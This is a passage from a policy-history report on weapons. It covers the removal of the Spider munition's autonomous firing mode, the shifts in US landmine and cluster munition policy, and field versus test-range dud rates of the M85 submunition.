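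The committee then moved the $19.7 million meant for Spider's remote control units, which the House of Representatives had approved in full, to research on controlling the weapon from a greater distance. It left unchanged a separate $51.9 million for the munitions, so the cut removed a little over a quarter of that year's money for buying Spider, or about 3 per cent of the $586 million the Pentagon expected the whole programme to cost. But the cut was effective because the munitions are of little use without control units to operate them.

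The transfer took effect. The *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2009) lists $19.0 million spent in fiscal year 2008 on a long-range capability "as directed by Congress" and shows no purchase of control units that year.

### The override disappears

*Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, an entry in the 2007 annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a control station that let the soldier keep control of the munitions or set them to act autonomously, "if authorized". A year later, DOT&E reported that the Army had removed the autonomous capability "due to congressional interest and FY08 budget actions", leaving operator control as the only way to fire.

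This is strong evidence because a government office with no obvious reason to flatter Congress named the cause of a specific design change, and the budget documents match its account in timing, amount and purpose.

The Pentagon's Inspector General gave a different explanation in an August 2008 audit of the Army's management of the programme. According to the audit, the Army had "determined" that it did not need the override to protect its troops, and had announced in July that it would field Spider without it. Both accounts may be partly true, since an army losing an argument over money can decide that it does not need the disputed feature. But DOT&E recorded two other things that year that the Army would not have had to do if the override had really been unnecessary.

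First, in May 2008 the senior military council that approves weapons requirements revised the number of casualties Spider had to inflict, to match what it could achieve with an operator in control. DOT&E did not publish the old or new figures. Second, the Army signed a two-year research contract to "mitigate the loss" of the autonomous mode. It also postponed the full-rate production contract by about nine months so that it could add whatever the research produced.

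### What the Army lost, and what became of Spider

After early trials at Fort Bragg in February and March 2009, DOT&E concluded that losing the autonomous mode, together with the system's complexity, reduced a unit's ability to "control and fight a munition field". DOT&E did not say how much each contributed, and it had already criticised the complexity in 2007, when Spider still had the autonomous mode.

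The Army then changed its training and the way soldiers used the weapon. In a second trial, in May 2010, soldiers achieved lethal effects in 15 of 16 missions, and DOT&E judged Spider effective. It linked the result to clear rules of engagement and efficient communication between the operator and observers who could see the field. These observers made up for some of what the software used to do. DOT&E's account of the trial does not mention jamming, so it does not address the Joint Chiefs' main objection.

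The same trial showed that Spider was hard to keep running. Only 9 of 30 control units met the requirement to work seven times before repair. Each unit also has a safety feature that permanently disables it if someone tampers with it, but the feature disabled 22 of 43 new units that nobody had tampered with. A platoon running a field of 20 units for 60 hours could use 86 disposable batteries, costing $2,400. None of these faults came from removing the override. The safety feature's false alarms are still an example of a design that errs on the safe side, because the Army lost a unit each time but no civilian was at risk.

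Despite these problems, the Army sent 66 partial Spider systems to three brigades in Afghanistan between February and May 2009. It cleared the weapon for full release to its units in fiscal year 2013, even though DOT&E had rated it poorly suited to field conditions the year before. The number of planned systems had fallen from 1,620 in 2005 to 907 in 2006 and 532 in 2008.

In 2018, ten years after the override was removed, an upgraded version with a new control unit still needed an operator to fire it. By then the main problem was reliability. The Army had originally required a 96 per cent chance of completing a 72-hour mission without a serious failure. In June 2018 it lowered the requirement to 91 per cent, and DOT&E estimated that the system had achieved 81 per cent.

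A larger programme, the Intelligent Munitions System, also moved towards operator control. It had absorbed three earlier projects, on which the Army had spent $172 million. In 2004 the Pentagon described it as working in "either an autonomous mode or via Man-in-the-Loop control". By 2009 the Army had renamed it Scorpion and described it as an anti-vehicle weapon that trained operators would control from up to 1.5 kilometres away. The Army did not explain the change. According to its budget papers, the Army closed the contract in September 2011 because of the cost. It gave the anti-vehicle role to a later version of Spider.

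### Who deserves the credit

One rival explanation is the landmine policy that the Bush administration announced in February 2004. It committed the United States to stop using "persistent" mines, which stay live indefinitely, after 2010, and to develop alternatives that destroy or deactivate themselves. The policy did not require an operator, although readers could infer that it did because DOT&E cited it in every one of these reports.

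The US landmine policy held that landmines still had a valid and essential role, and it limited how long they could last but not who could set them off. In 2005 DOT&E said in a single entry that Spider could act autonomously and that it met the policy's requirements. Human Rights Watch blamed the policy for the new mines because the policy had dropped the goal of joining the Mine Ban Treaty.

The policy may have helped indirectly. The Army had promised to give up its persistent mines by the end of 2010, and DOT&E was warning of a gap until there were enough Spiders to replace them. That deadline gave the Army a reason to avoid a long dispute with Congress. Laying victim-activated munitions in Afghanistan would also have been awkward, because the country had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. But the Army requested Spider for Afghanistan in August 2008, three months after the casualty requirement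 changed, so that request is unlikely to have started the process.

That leaves Congress as the main cause, and the campaigners' share is harder to measure. The strongest argument for their influence is that Human Rights Watch and the US Campaign to Ban Landmines objected publicly to the override, Congress ordered its study within months, and less than two years later a Senate committee cut the money because of the same feature. Specter, who had co-sponsored the bill, sat on the defence budget subcommittee.

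Congress did not need campaigners to find the override, though, because the Pentagon had described it to Congress in 2001. Human Rights Watch itself took much of its information from Pentagon reports. In October 2002, before the 2005 campaign, House and Senate negotiators told the Army to make sure its next "intelligent minefield" complied with the Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States had not signed. Leahy also had a long record on the issue. The Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, called the search for landmine alternatives his "brainchild".

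The 2002 instruction is evidence of the campaigners' best-documented influence, which came through the treaty they had helped bring about. The treaty distinguished weapons set off by a victim from those set off by an operator, and the Senate committee made the same distinction in 2007. Leahy gave the ICBL "enormous credit" for the treaty in his speech on the bill.

It is unclear whether campaigners influenced the 2007 budget paragraph itself. The committee did not mention them, and in its budget tables, the column for the senators who requested each change is blank for Spider.

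## Mines and cluster munitions: changes in design and changes in use

Spider was still in development when Congress objected to it, so the Army could change the design before many units had the weapon. Most mines and cluster munitions were already in depots when campaigns against them began. A government that wanted fewer civilian casualties could replace these weapons with better-made ones, restrict where commanders used them, or scrap them. Policy memos, contracts and stockpile records show which option a government chose.

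The United States has left the fullest record. It joined neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so it could keep both weapons. It has rewritten its policies on them several times since 2001.

### US landmine policy, 2004 to 2025

American policies distinguish persistent mines from "non-persistent" ones, which have both self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Authority to use mines has moved between civilian officials in Washington and the combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run operations in each region.

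| Policy | Where US forces could use antipersonnel mines | Who could authorise use | Design rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 (Bush) | Non-persistent mines anywhere; persistent ones only in Korea, until the end of 2010 | The president, for persistent anti-vehicle mines outside Korea | Self-destruction and self-deactivation in all mines after 2010 |
| 2014–16 (Obama) | Korean Peninsula only | Civilian leaders | No new antipersonnel mines of any design |
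| 2020 (Trump) | No geographic limit | Combatant commanders | Self-destruction within 30 days, with self-deactivation as a back-up |
| 2022 (Biden) | Korean Peninsula only | Commanders lost their general authority | No new antipersonnel mines of any design |
| December 2025 (Trump) | No geographic limit | Combatant commanders | Self-destruction within 30 days, with self-deactivation as a back-up |

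Presidents imposed the Korea-only limit twice and lifted it twice. Both times they imposed it, they cited the Mine Ban Treaty. Barack Obama's administration announced the first part of its policy on the last day of a treaty conference in Mozambique and promised to look for solutions that would let the United States join, according to the online law journal Just Security. Joe Biden's policy was meant to align most American actions with the treaty, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group. When Donald Trump cancelled the Obama limit in 2020, the White House said the limit could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage".

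The design rule changed much less. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) shares most of its wording with the interim policy attached to a memo of 2 December 2025 from the Department of War (2025), the administration's current name for the same department. Both policies require every activated mine, whether soldiers lay it by hand or aircraft scatter it, to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a back-up that deactivates it. That is stricter than the 1996 protocol, which exempts fenced minefields and sets no firm limit for anti-vehicle mines.

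The later text is looser in one respect, the destruction of stockpiles. In 2020 the department was still committed to destroying the persistent mines in its inactive stockpiles. Since December 2025 it destroys only mines that are inoperable or unsafe, so usable persistent mines stay in storage, although the policy forbids commanders to lay them.

Pete Hegseth, who signed the 2025 memo as secretary, gave officials until 2 March 2026, 90 days, to recommend a permanent policy. No permanent policy appears to have become public. In April, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked what the current policy was. In mid-2026, FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* still described the December memo as the rule in force. Hegseth said he expected the permanent policy to have no geographic limits and to give authority to commanders. He did not list the 30-day rule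 among his expectations, though he promised to meet legal obligations and limit harm to non-combatants. The parts of the design rule that go beyond the 1996 protocol could therefore still disappear.

### Why the design rule lasted

The armed forces gave up very little by keeping the 30-day rule. The Pentagon said in 2020, in answers that Army Recognition reproduced, that its operational inventory held no persistent mines. Hegseth also credited non-persistent mines with reducing the risk to American forces.

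Those reasons are a weaker explanation for the decision to give up persistent hand-laid mines, which the Army had planned to use in Korea. The Bush administration promised this in 2004, in the same policy that dropped the goal of joining the Mine Ban Treaty. It seems to have offered a safer design in place of a ban. If so, campaigners deserve some credit for the change, even though they did not ask for it.

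Officials then used the safer design to argue for wider use. The White House described the mines allowed under the 2020 policy as "specifically designed to reduce unintended harm to civilians". Hegseth argued in 2025 that mines which reliably expire "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks". Campaigners had worried in 2011 that a design standard would make cluster munitions respectable again, and in the landmine memos officials make that kind of argument. But the same administration wanted fewer restrictions on its commanders generally, so it might have lifted the geographic limit even without the safer design.

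### What American forces did with their mines

The written limits had little effect on use. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* records that the United States, despite staying outside the treaty, used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It produced no new ones, and it transferred none that the treaty prohibits until 2024. This restraint lasted through periods when commanders could use expiring mines almost anywhere, including a decade of war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

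Stigma is one possible reason, since many American allies in those wars belonged to the treaty. Another is that the troops were patrolling roads and villages, where a minefield would have hindered their own movement. It is not possible to tell from the record how much each reason mattered.

The Biden administration gave up its policy on transferring antipersonnel mines when a partner badly needed them, but it kept the design standard. In November 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine, and twelve days later he agreed to a second batch, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Ukraine belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, so it broke its obligations by accepting them. American officials defended the transfer by pointing out that the mines were non-persistent.

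In March 2026, during the war with Iran, images appeared of BLU-91/B anti-vehicle mines scattered near the Iranian city of Shiraz. Three weapons experts told the investigative group Bellingcat that the mines seemed to come from the American Gator system, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have it. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. Human Rights Watch, which reviewed geolocated images, asked Hegseth about reports that the mines had killed civilians. Gator can also deliver antipersonnel mines, but the reports mention only anti-vehicle mines. Gator mines have self-destructed on schedule since the 1980s, but if the reports are right, this did not protect people who encountered them in the first days after they landed.

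### The 1 per cent standard for cluster munitions

American policy on cluster munitions began with a design rule. In January 2001 Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered that submunitions entering full production from fiscal year 2005 must work at least 99 per cent of the time. The order did not apply to the hundreds of millions of submunitions already stockpiled.

Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, extended the standard to use. In June 2008, three weeks after other governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, he ordered that after 2018 American forces could use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising a congressional review, called the rule "unwaiverable". The magazine article *America's Dark History of Killing Its Own Troops With Cluster Munitions* quotes the order's stated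 purpose of minimising unintended harm to civilians.

Together, the date of Gates's policy and the reason he gave for it are good evidence of outside influence. He had offered the policy as an alternative to a treaty that the United States had refused to sign, and his stated reason was the same as the campaigners'.

The standard changed at least one weapon. The Army's M30 guided rocket scattered 404 submunitions, so even at a 1 per cent dud rate each rocket would have left about four unexploded. To comply with the Gates policy, the Army developed the Alternative Warhead, which replaces the submunitions with a single charge that bursts above the target and throws out roughly 180,000 small tungsten fragments. If the charge fails, it leaves one large dud instead of several small ones. The rocket's satellite guidance helped make this possible, because an accurate rocket doesn't have to spread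 explosives over as wide an area. The Army put the new warhead into production in the mid-2010s, and Ukraine has since fired many rockets that carry it.

Other replacements came more slowly, and in November 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the deadline, which was about a year away. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* explains that commanders may now use older munitions in extreme situations, and that the department will keep them until it has enough better ones, with no new deadline. Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* reports that the 1 per cent standard still applied to purchases, but that the department could also buy munitions with "advanced features" to reduce the danger from duds, whatever their failure rate.

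As with landmines, the restriction on use was dropped first, and the purchasing rule survived in a weaker form. A purchasing rule affects future contracts, while the 2018 deadline would have taken away weapons that commanders already had. The Defense Department argued that losing them would create a "critical capability gap" and could lead to the deaths of both soldiers and civilians.

American forces still did not fire the old stock. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, a profile by the research arm of the two ban campaigns, they last used cluster munitions in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, apart from one strike in Yemen in 2009. The government had budgeted nothing for new ones since 2007.

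But the United States gave its old cluster munitions to Ukraine. Biden approved transfers from July 2023, using a waiver to get round Congress's export ban, and Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions* reports at least seven transfers by October 2024. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 more American-made munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). One of the companies involved is in Bulgaria, which is a party to the treaty banning cluster munitions.

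### A new shell from Israel

In September 2025 the U.S. Army ordered its first new cluster shell in many years, the XM1208, from Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. The contract database HigherGov lists no competing bidders and $210.5 million committed so far, under a ceiling of $829.1 million.

The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) traces the M999 shell back to Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon. After Israel's use of cluster munitions there drew international criticism, the state-owned manufacturer IMI Systems promised a weapon that would do less harm to civilians and to Israel's reputation, and developed the M999. The US Army began testing the shell in 2017 and later renamed it.

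Each XM1208 shell releases nine bomblets that burst in the air, and each bomblet holds 1,200 pieces of tungsten. The Army's older M483A1 shell carried 88 submunitions. If 1 per cent of each type of submunition failed, 100 old shells would leave 88 duds and 100 new ones would leave nine. The Army designed the XM1208 for a dud rate below 1 per cent, with several fail-safe fuses. A spokesman said it had passed all the tests needed to comply with the department's cluster munition policy.

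The M999 is therefore a safer design in theory, and criticism of Israel's conduct in Lebanon seems to have been one reason for it. Nobody has published data on its failure rate in combat, and the failure rates that makers gave for the earlier M85 proved far too low. The M999's bomblets spread fragments over an area instead of each seeking a single target, so the shell would not meet the convention's targeting condition, even though its nine submunitions are within the limit.

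Campaigners object that the purchase makes cluster munitions normal again. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the "powerful stigma" against these weapons had helped keep American forces from using them since 2009, and that buying new ones weakens that stigma. The Army could answer that it is replacing worse shells, but this would be more convincing if the department had restored a deadline for retiring the old ones, which remain in stock.

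### What treaty members gave up

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions mostly scrapped their cluster munitions. By September 2026, 42 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Only six still hold live munitions for training and research. Germany has the most, with 50 munitions and 3,150 submunitions, according to Handicap International. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that members of the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines by late 2024.

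Some of this would have happened anyway because munitions age, as Human Rights Watch pointed out about the American offer in 2011. But the treaty also led armies to give up weapons they considered modern. Britain withdrew the M85 from service in 2008, and Norway gave it up too.

There is less evidence of better engineering. Germany kept its SMArt 155 shell, and France and Sweden kept a similar one called Bonus. Both predate the Oslo talks, so the treaty left existing sensor-fuzed shells in place and removed other cluster munitions. Armies replaced many of these with guided rockets and shells that carry a single explosive charge. The replacements leave far fewer duds, but armies were already buying them for their accuracy.

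### Companies that stopped

Public pressure also affected manufacturers, with mixed results. UN News (2025) reported that 18 countries had stopped producing cluster munitions, and all but Argentina are now treaty members. Governments made most of those decisions, but three companies in countries outside the treaty also stopped production.

The American company Textron announced in August 2016 that it would stop making the CBU-105, a sensor-fuzed bomb that carries more submunitions than the convention allows. Textron blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. A few months earlier, the Obama administration had reportedly held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia after Human Rights Watch and others documented its use of the bombs in Yemen. Campaigners thus had a fairly direct effect on Textron's market, and they helped end production of one of the few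 American cluster munitions that came close to meeting the Pentagon's own standard.

Norway's state pension fund and other investors had excluded Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate, for years. In 2020 Hanwha moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company, Korea Defense Industry, and gave up ownership. South Korea is still among the countries where researchers found evidence of new production in 2025 and 2026.

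Elbit, a private Israeli company, took over IMI Systems in 2018. Investors in countries that had joined the ban on cluster munitions objected to the M999, and Elbit cancelled the shell and pledged not to make such weapons. The Israeli government had set up Tomer the same year with no such restriction, and Tomer now makes the shell for the United States. The Intercept found that an Army publication from 2024 still listed Elbit as a production partner.

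In the Hanwha and Elbit cases, the investors got what they asked for, but production continued under an owner less exposed to their pressure. Neither company responded by improving the weapon. An investor who excludes any maker of cluster munitions gives the company no reason to reduce the dud rate, because it would still be excluded if its shells had fewer duds.

### Other reasons for the changes

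The danger that duds posed to American troops probably explains part of the American standard. In the 1991 Gulf War, American units advanced across ground that their own artillery and aircraft had covered with submunitions, and Human Rights Watch later attributed at least 80 American casualties to the duds. Cohen issued his 99 per cent rule nearly three years before the Cluster Munition Coalition existed, so the coalition cannot have caused it. Individual groups had already criticised the weapon, however, including after the 1999 air war over Kosovo.

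Troop safety cannot be the whole explanation. In 2017, officials cited it to defend the old munitions, arguing that soldiers would be in greater danger without them. An army worried mainly about its own casualties from duds would also have had good reason to replace the old stock during the 1990s, but the standard became binding on old munitions only in 2008, when the treaty was new and the stated concern was civilians.

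Clearance costs are a weaker explanation. Treaty members' work on cluster munition contamination, including clearance, cost about $116 million in 2025, according to Handicap International. Foreign donors paid about $74 million of that, and Germany spent another $33 million on its own contaminated land. The army that fires a cluster munition seldom pays to clear it, so the expense gives weapons buyers little reason to demand a better fuse. The United States has been the largest funder of demining for decades, but the money comes from aid budgets. Its government froze foreign aid in February 2025 while preparing to buy new shells.

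Obsolescence is a more plausible explanation. According to FAS, the Congressional Research Service suggested that precision weapons might be making cluster munitions militarily irrelevant, much as chemical weapons lost relevance between the world wars. That would help explain why the United States stopped budgeting for them in 2007, before the treaty and the Gates policy. It would also explain why many European armies gave them up with little resistance.

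The war in Ukraine has weakened the argument that governments gave up cluster munitions because they were obsolete. Both sides fire them heavily, and the US Army wants new cluster shells. Obsolescence probably made it easier for governments to join the ban in 2008, when few European armies expected a long artillery war. It does not explain why members other than Lithuania, which has withdrawn, have kept to the ban since the weapons began to look useful again in 2022.

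### Use and harm in 2026

The latest figures come from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's two annual reports, published in September and November 2026. The totals overlap a little because the landmine report also counts people injured by other kinds of unexploded ordnance.

| | Landmines and unexploded ordnance | Cluster munitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People killed or injured in 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
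| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |
| Civilian share in 2025 | 84% | 87% |
| Country with most casualties in 2025 | Myanmar (1,891) | Ukraine (927) |
| Governments reported as users | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Treaty membership | 162 | 112, plus 12 signatories |
| Withdrawals | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

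The mine total rose by about 10 per cent from the 2024 figure that UN News reported. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) counts 1,955 people killed and 4,930 injured, and the fate of the remaining 44 is unknown. Half of the civilian casualties were children, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Syria had 1,602 casualties, over 50 per cent more than in 2024, because people were returning to contaminated land after the Assad government fell.

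These numbers are weak evidence of whether mines have become better or worse made. Most of the rise came from Syria, where people were returning home to land that was already contaminated. Much mine use also falls outside design rules. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea have never joined the CCW, so its rules on timers and detectability do not bind them. Armed groups in at least a dozen other countries also laid mines.

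The cluster munition total rose by nearly 240 per cent, according to the Mines Advisory Group, a demining charity (MAG, 2026). Part of the increase may come from better counting, because the 2024 total left out about 40 attacks that had no published casualty figures.

Of the 1,063 casualties in 2025, attacks caused 946 and leftover submunitions caused 117. A perfect self-destruct mechanism would have prevented at most 11 per cent of that year's casualties. Remnants account for a much larger share over the long run, causing three-quarters of the roughly 24,800 casualties the Monitor has recorded since the 1960s, according to The Intercept. Much of the harm from the duds now lying in Ukraine is still to come, and a better fuse could have prevented some of it. But a better fuse would not have protected people from the bomblets that exploded on landing. To protect them, armies would have had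 to stop firing cluster munitions near them.

Researchers have confirmed no use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any country since it joined the treaty banning them. Someone fired cluster munitions in Mali, a member, in May 2026, but nobody has established who. Outside the treaty, 18 countries produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Researchers found evidence of new production in nine of them: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. There are also unconfirmed reports of recent use by Israel, Pakistan and possibly the United States.

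American officials condemn cluster munitions when others use them. In March 2026 the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, called them "inherently indiscriminate" after Iran fired them at Israel. Human Rights Watch pointed out in *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) that the United States keeps stocks of them and is buying more. Three months before Cooper spoke, the United States had voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the Convention on Cluster Munitions, joined only by Russia. The stigma was strong enough to make the weapon useful for accusing an enemy, but it did not stop the United States from buying more.

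The Mine Ban Treaty has lost more support. Besides the five withdrawals, Ukraine told the United Nations that it had suspended the treaty during the war, although the treaty does not allow suspension, and researchers found that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in the same period, but none of them faces a threat like the one the departing countries see in Russia.

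Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines again, according to the Arms Control Association. All three still belong to the 1996 protocol, so their new mines must contain enough metal for a detector to find, and any scattered from aircraft or artillery must stop working within the protocol's time limits. But a hand-laid mine in a fenced and guarded field along the Russian border can lawfully have no timer.

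## Test ranges and battlefields: whether the safety features worked

American officials lifted the limits on landmine use partly on the argument that the mines reliably expire, and the US Army is buying a new cluster shell on the promise of a dud rate below 1 per cent. Both claims rely on figures from test ranges. There is little evidence to check such figures against, because few people return to a battlefield to count the weapons that failed. Researchers in southern Lebanon did this for the M85, the self-destructing submunition that many governments wanted to exempt from the cluster munition ban, and a clearance company in Kuwait did it for American mines.

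### How the M85 works

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared the M85 submunition's test results with its performance in combat. Dullum was chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which advises Norway's armed forces. Norway's foreign ministry, which was then leading the talks on a ban, paid for the work. The ministry therefore had an interest in the result, but Norway's army also owned M85s and had long vouched for them.

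The researchers chose the M85 for its reputation and because it was the only self-destructing submunition with documented combat use, first by British forces in Iraq and then by Israeli forces in Lebanon.

An artillery shell of the type used in Lebanon carries 49 M85s in stacks. A few hundred metres above the ground, a small charge pushes them out of the back of the spinning shell, and each one must then arm in the air. The spin throws a locking pin outwards, while a ribbon unfurls and unscrews the striker, a pointed rod. This frees a metal slide, which moves sideways until its detonator sits under the striker. The same movement lights a slow-burning delay.

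When the M85 hits the ground, the striker should drop onto the detonator and set off the main charge. If that fails, the delay should fire the detonator 15 seconds after being lit, usually 5 to 7 seconds after landing. Both mechanisms use the same detonator and work only if the slide has moved all the way across.

### The Norwegian trial

For years Norway's government believed that fewer than 1 per cent of its M85s would fail. It lost that confidence when the press reported that 2.3 per cent of British M85s had failed in a 2005 trial on a Norwegian range, and 2.04 per cent of Norway's own. The defence minister ordered a larger trial. In autumn 2006 gunners fired 192 shells, containing 9,408 M85s, onto a flat gravel field at Hjerkinn, where microphones and optical sensors recorded every explosion. Of the 9,408, 104 failed to explode, or 1.11 per cent.

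### Counting duds in Lebanon

Israel did not release data on how many M85s it had fired or where, so the researchers worked out the number from debris. A shell that opens normally leaves an empty casing, a base section and the metal plate that pushed out the load. Each shell holds 49 M85s, so if a team can establish how many shells opened over a field, it can calculate how many M85s they released.

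A clearance team from Norwegian People's Aid searched the ground with detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres. It photographed each dud, recorded its position and kept searching until it was 50 metres past the last find. The researchers also counted duds that soldiers had already removed, but only if they could establish where those had been. They confirmed 19 M85 sites, studied six closely, and found enough evidence at three to calculate a dud rate.

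| Site | Shells that opened normally | M85s released | Duds | Dud rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stony ground near Aytarun | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Olive groves near Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Valley at Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The three sites together had 42 duds from at most 392 M85s, or nearly 11 per cent. A 1 per cent failure rate would have left about four. At the other three sites, the researchers could establish only that the rate was well above 1 per cent. One of these had at least 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. At a 1 per cent failure rate, it would have taken about 40 shells aimed at the same spot to leave that many.

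King and colleagues left out duds from shells that had themselves malfunctioned, since those failures revealed little about the M85. At Bafliyah, three other shells had opened too low or hit the ground unopened, and they left 43 duds. A quarter of the M85s from all four shells there failed to explode, and this was the rate that mattered to the people who farmed the site.

The researchers acknowledged that their sample was biased. They listed only sites where somebody had reported unexploded munitions, so they would have missed any strike that left no duds. But this bias is too small to explain the result. If each of a shell's 49 M85s had a 1 per cent chance of failing, about 61 per cent of shells would leave no duds and go unreported. The remaining shells would leave about 1.3 duds each on average, or 2.6 per cent of their M85s.

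The average dud rate for Lebanon could still have been lower than 10 per cent. At another site the Mines Advisory Group estimated 1.5 to 3 per cent after a quick visit, though it expected a full search to find more duds. The evidence from Iraq is anecdotal. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who had worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 per cent. British commanders had assumed 0.74 per cent.

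### Why the test results were better

The hard gravel at Hjerkinn suited the impact fuze. The sensors recorded only 26 explosions attributed to the self-destruct delay, and searchers found nine more M85s that had armed but not exploded because the delay had failed. A trial of more than 9,000 submunitions therefore tested the self-destruct mechanism only 35 times. It worked in 74 per cent of those cases, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 86 per cent. On mud, snow or thick vegetation, more M85s would have failed on landing and depended on the delay.

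Many of the duds were damaged as they left the shell. The fuze of each M85 sits inside the base of the next. As the spin throws the outer stacks apart, one M85 can lever against another and crimp the slot in which the slide moves. The slide then sticks and the M85 never arms. Other duds collided in the air, lost their ribbons or were hit by fragments from neighbours that exploded early.

A stronger propellant charge produces faster spin, which makes this damage more likely. The failure rate at Hjerkinn was 0.92 per cent with the weaker of two charges and 1.47 per cent with the stronger. Some Israeli and British guns have longer barrels and can fire a stronger charge than any Norway tested. Nobody outside the Israeli army knows which charge its gunners used in Lebanon.

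The Norwegian figures also show that a back-up helps little when it can fail for the same reason as the main mechanism. The trial left 104 duds, and would have left 130 without the delay. If the two mechanisms had failed independently, a delay that works about three times in four would have cut the 130 to about 33. But 95 of the 104 duds had never armed, and neither mechanism can work in an unarmed M85. Even a perfect delay would have left those 95 duds, a dud rate still slightly above 1 per cent.

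In Lebanon, by contrast, about half the duds from shells that opened normally were fully armed, and a jammed slide cannot explain those failures. King and colleagues suspected faulty explosive parts, such as the shared detonator. The Israeli M85s dated from 1990 and were nearly twice as old as those Norway tested. The researchers doubted that this age difference mattered much, but they quoted a US Army fuze specialist who warned that burning delays are very sensitive to ageing. The armed duds are a reason to take ageing more seriously than the researchers did.

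A test range is the better place to find out why a weapon fails. The testers know exactly how many submunitions they fired, can change one condition at a time, and can tell an explosion on impact from a delayed one. But they can't reproduce every kind of ground, weather and storage. At Hjerkinn, the trial stopped on a windy day because the noise interfered with the microphones. A field survey captures the conditions of a real war but finds only the submunitions that failed, so nobody could tell how many M85s the self-destruct delay had destroyed in Lebanon.

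Tests can also make a weapon look worse than it would be in war. *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by the US congressional audit office (GAO), noted that rockets with a 23 per cent dud rate had been cooled to −25°F (−32°C) before firing. The Army had not retested them at temperatures like those of the Gulf War.

### Duds in a concrete mixer

Some manufacturers and governments count only armed duds and call the result a "hazardous dud rate". By that measure, the M85's rate at Hjerkinn was about 0.1 per cent, or nine of 9,408. Its manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, claimed 0.06 per cent in a letter to an Australian Senate inquiry and compared this with 20 to 40 per cent for older American types, but the American figures covered all duds, armed or not. In Lebanon, about 5 per cent of the M85s released were armed duds.

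The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment expected unarmed duds to be harmless, and tested whether they were. Its staff ran 133 unarmed duds from the 2006 trial in concrete mixers, one at a time, for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling and transport. Eighteen of the 93 M85s and 14 of the 40 duds of a German type exploded, destroying 32 mixers. Dropping duds 12 metres onto a steel floor set off only 2.4 per cent of the M85s.

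Four out of five M85s survived half an hour in a mixer, which is rougher treatment than most duds will ever receive. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the risk to someone who brushes against one. But it disproved the claim that an unarmed dud cannot explode, because the tumbling had evidently completed the interrupted arming sequence. In tests on M85s without explosives, a single light hammer blow could be enough to arm one.

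The self-destruct feature can also make clearance more dangerous. Deminers can often make an older American submunition safe by pushing its slide back, but an armed M85's slide locks in place. An armed M85 also has two mechanisms that could set it off instead of one. In April 2007 a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 while working in her garden.

### Fewer duds, but still thousands

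King and colleagues still found that the M85 failed significantly less often than the older American submunitions used in the same war. The American types had no self-destruct mechanism, but the researchers could not say how much of the difference came from that and how much from the M85's newer manufacture, better materials or storage. The Norwegian trial suggests that careful construction mattered more, since the self-destruct delay removed only a fifth of the duds there.

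Israeli press reports put the number of submunitions fired into southern Lebanon at about four million, most of them American types. The UN-supported mine action centre there considered a 25 per cent failure rate realistic, which would mean a million duds. If all the submunitions had failed at the M85's rate of about 10 per cent, there would have been about 400,000 duds. Even a 1 per cent rate would have left 40,000.

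Supporters of design rules can point to the 600,000 fewer duds, but the benefit shrinks if commanders fire more, or nearer to houses, because they trust the safer design. According to King and colleagues, Human Rights Watch suspected British forces in Iraq of doing this.

Norwegian People's Aid re-released *M85* (2007) in September 2025, after Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty. In a notice for the re-release, the organisation's secretary general, Raymond Johansen, compared two versions of an American missile. At a 10 per cent failure rate, 500 missiles with a single warhead would leave 50 duds, while 500 carrying 950 submunitions each would leave 47,500. Johansen also rejected the idea that any submunition could achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. That is a prediction by an organisation that campaigns against cluster munitions, but no published combat data contradict it.

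### How many tests prove a low failure rate

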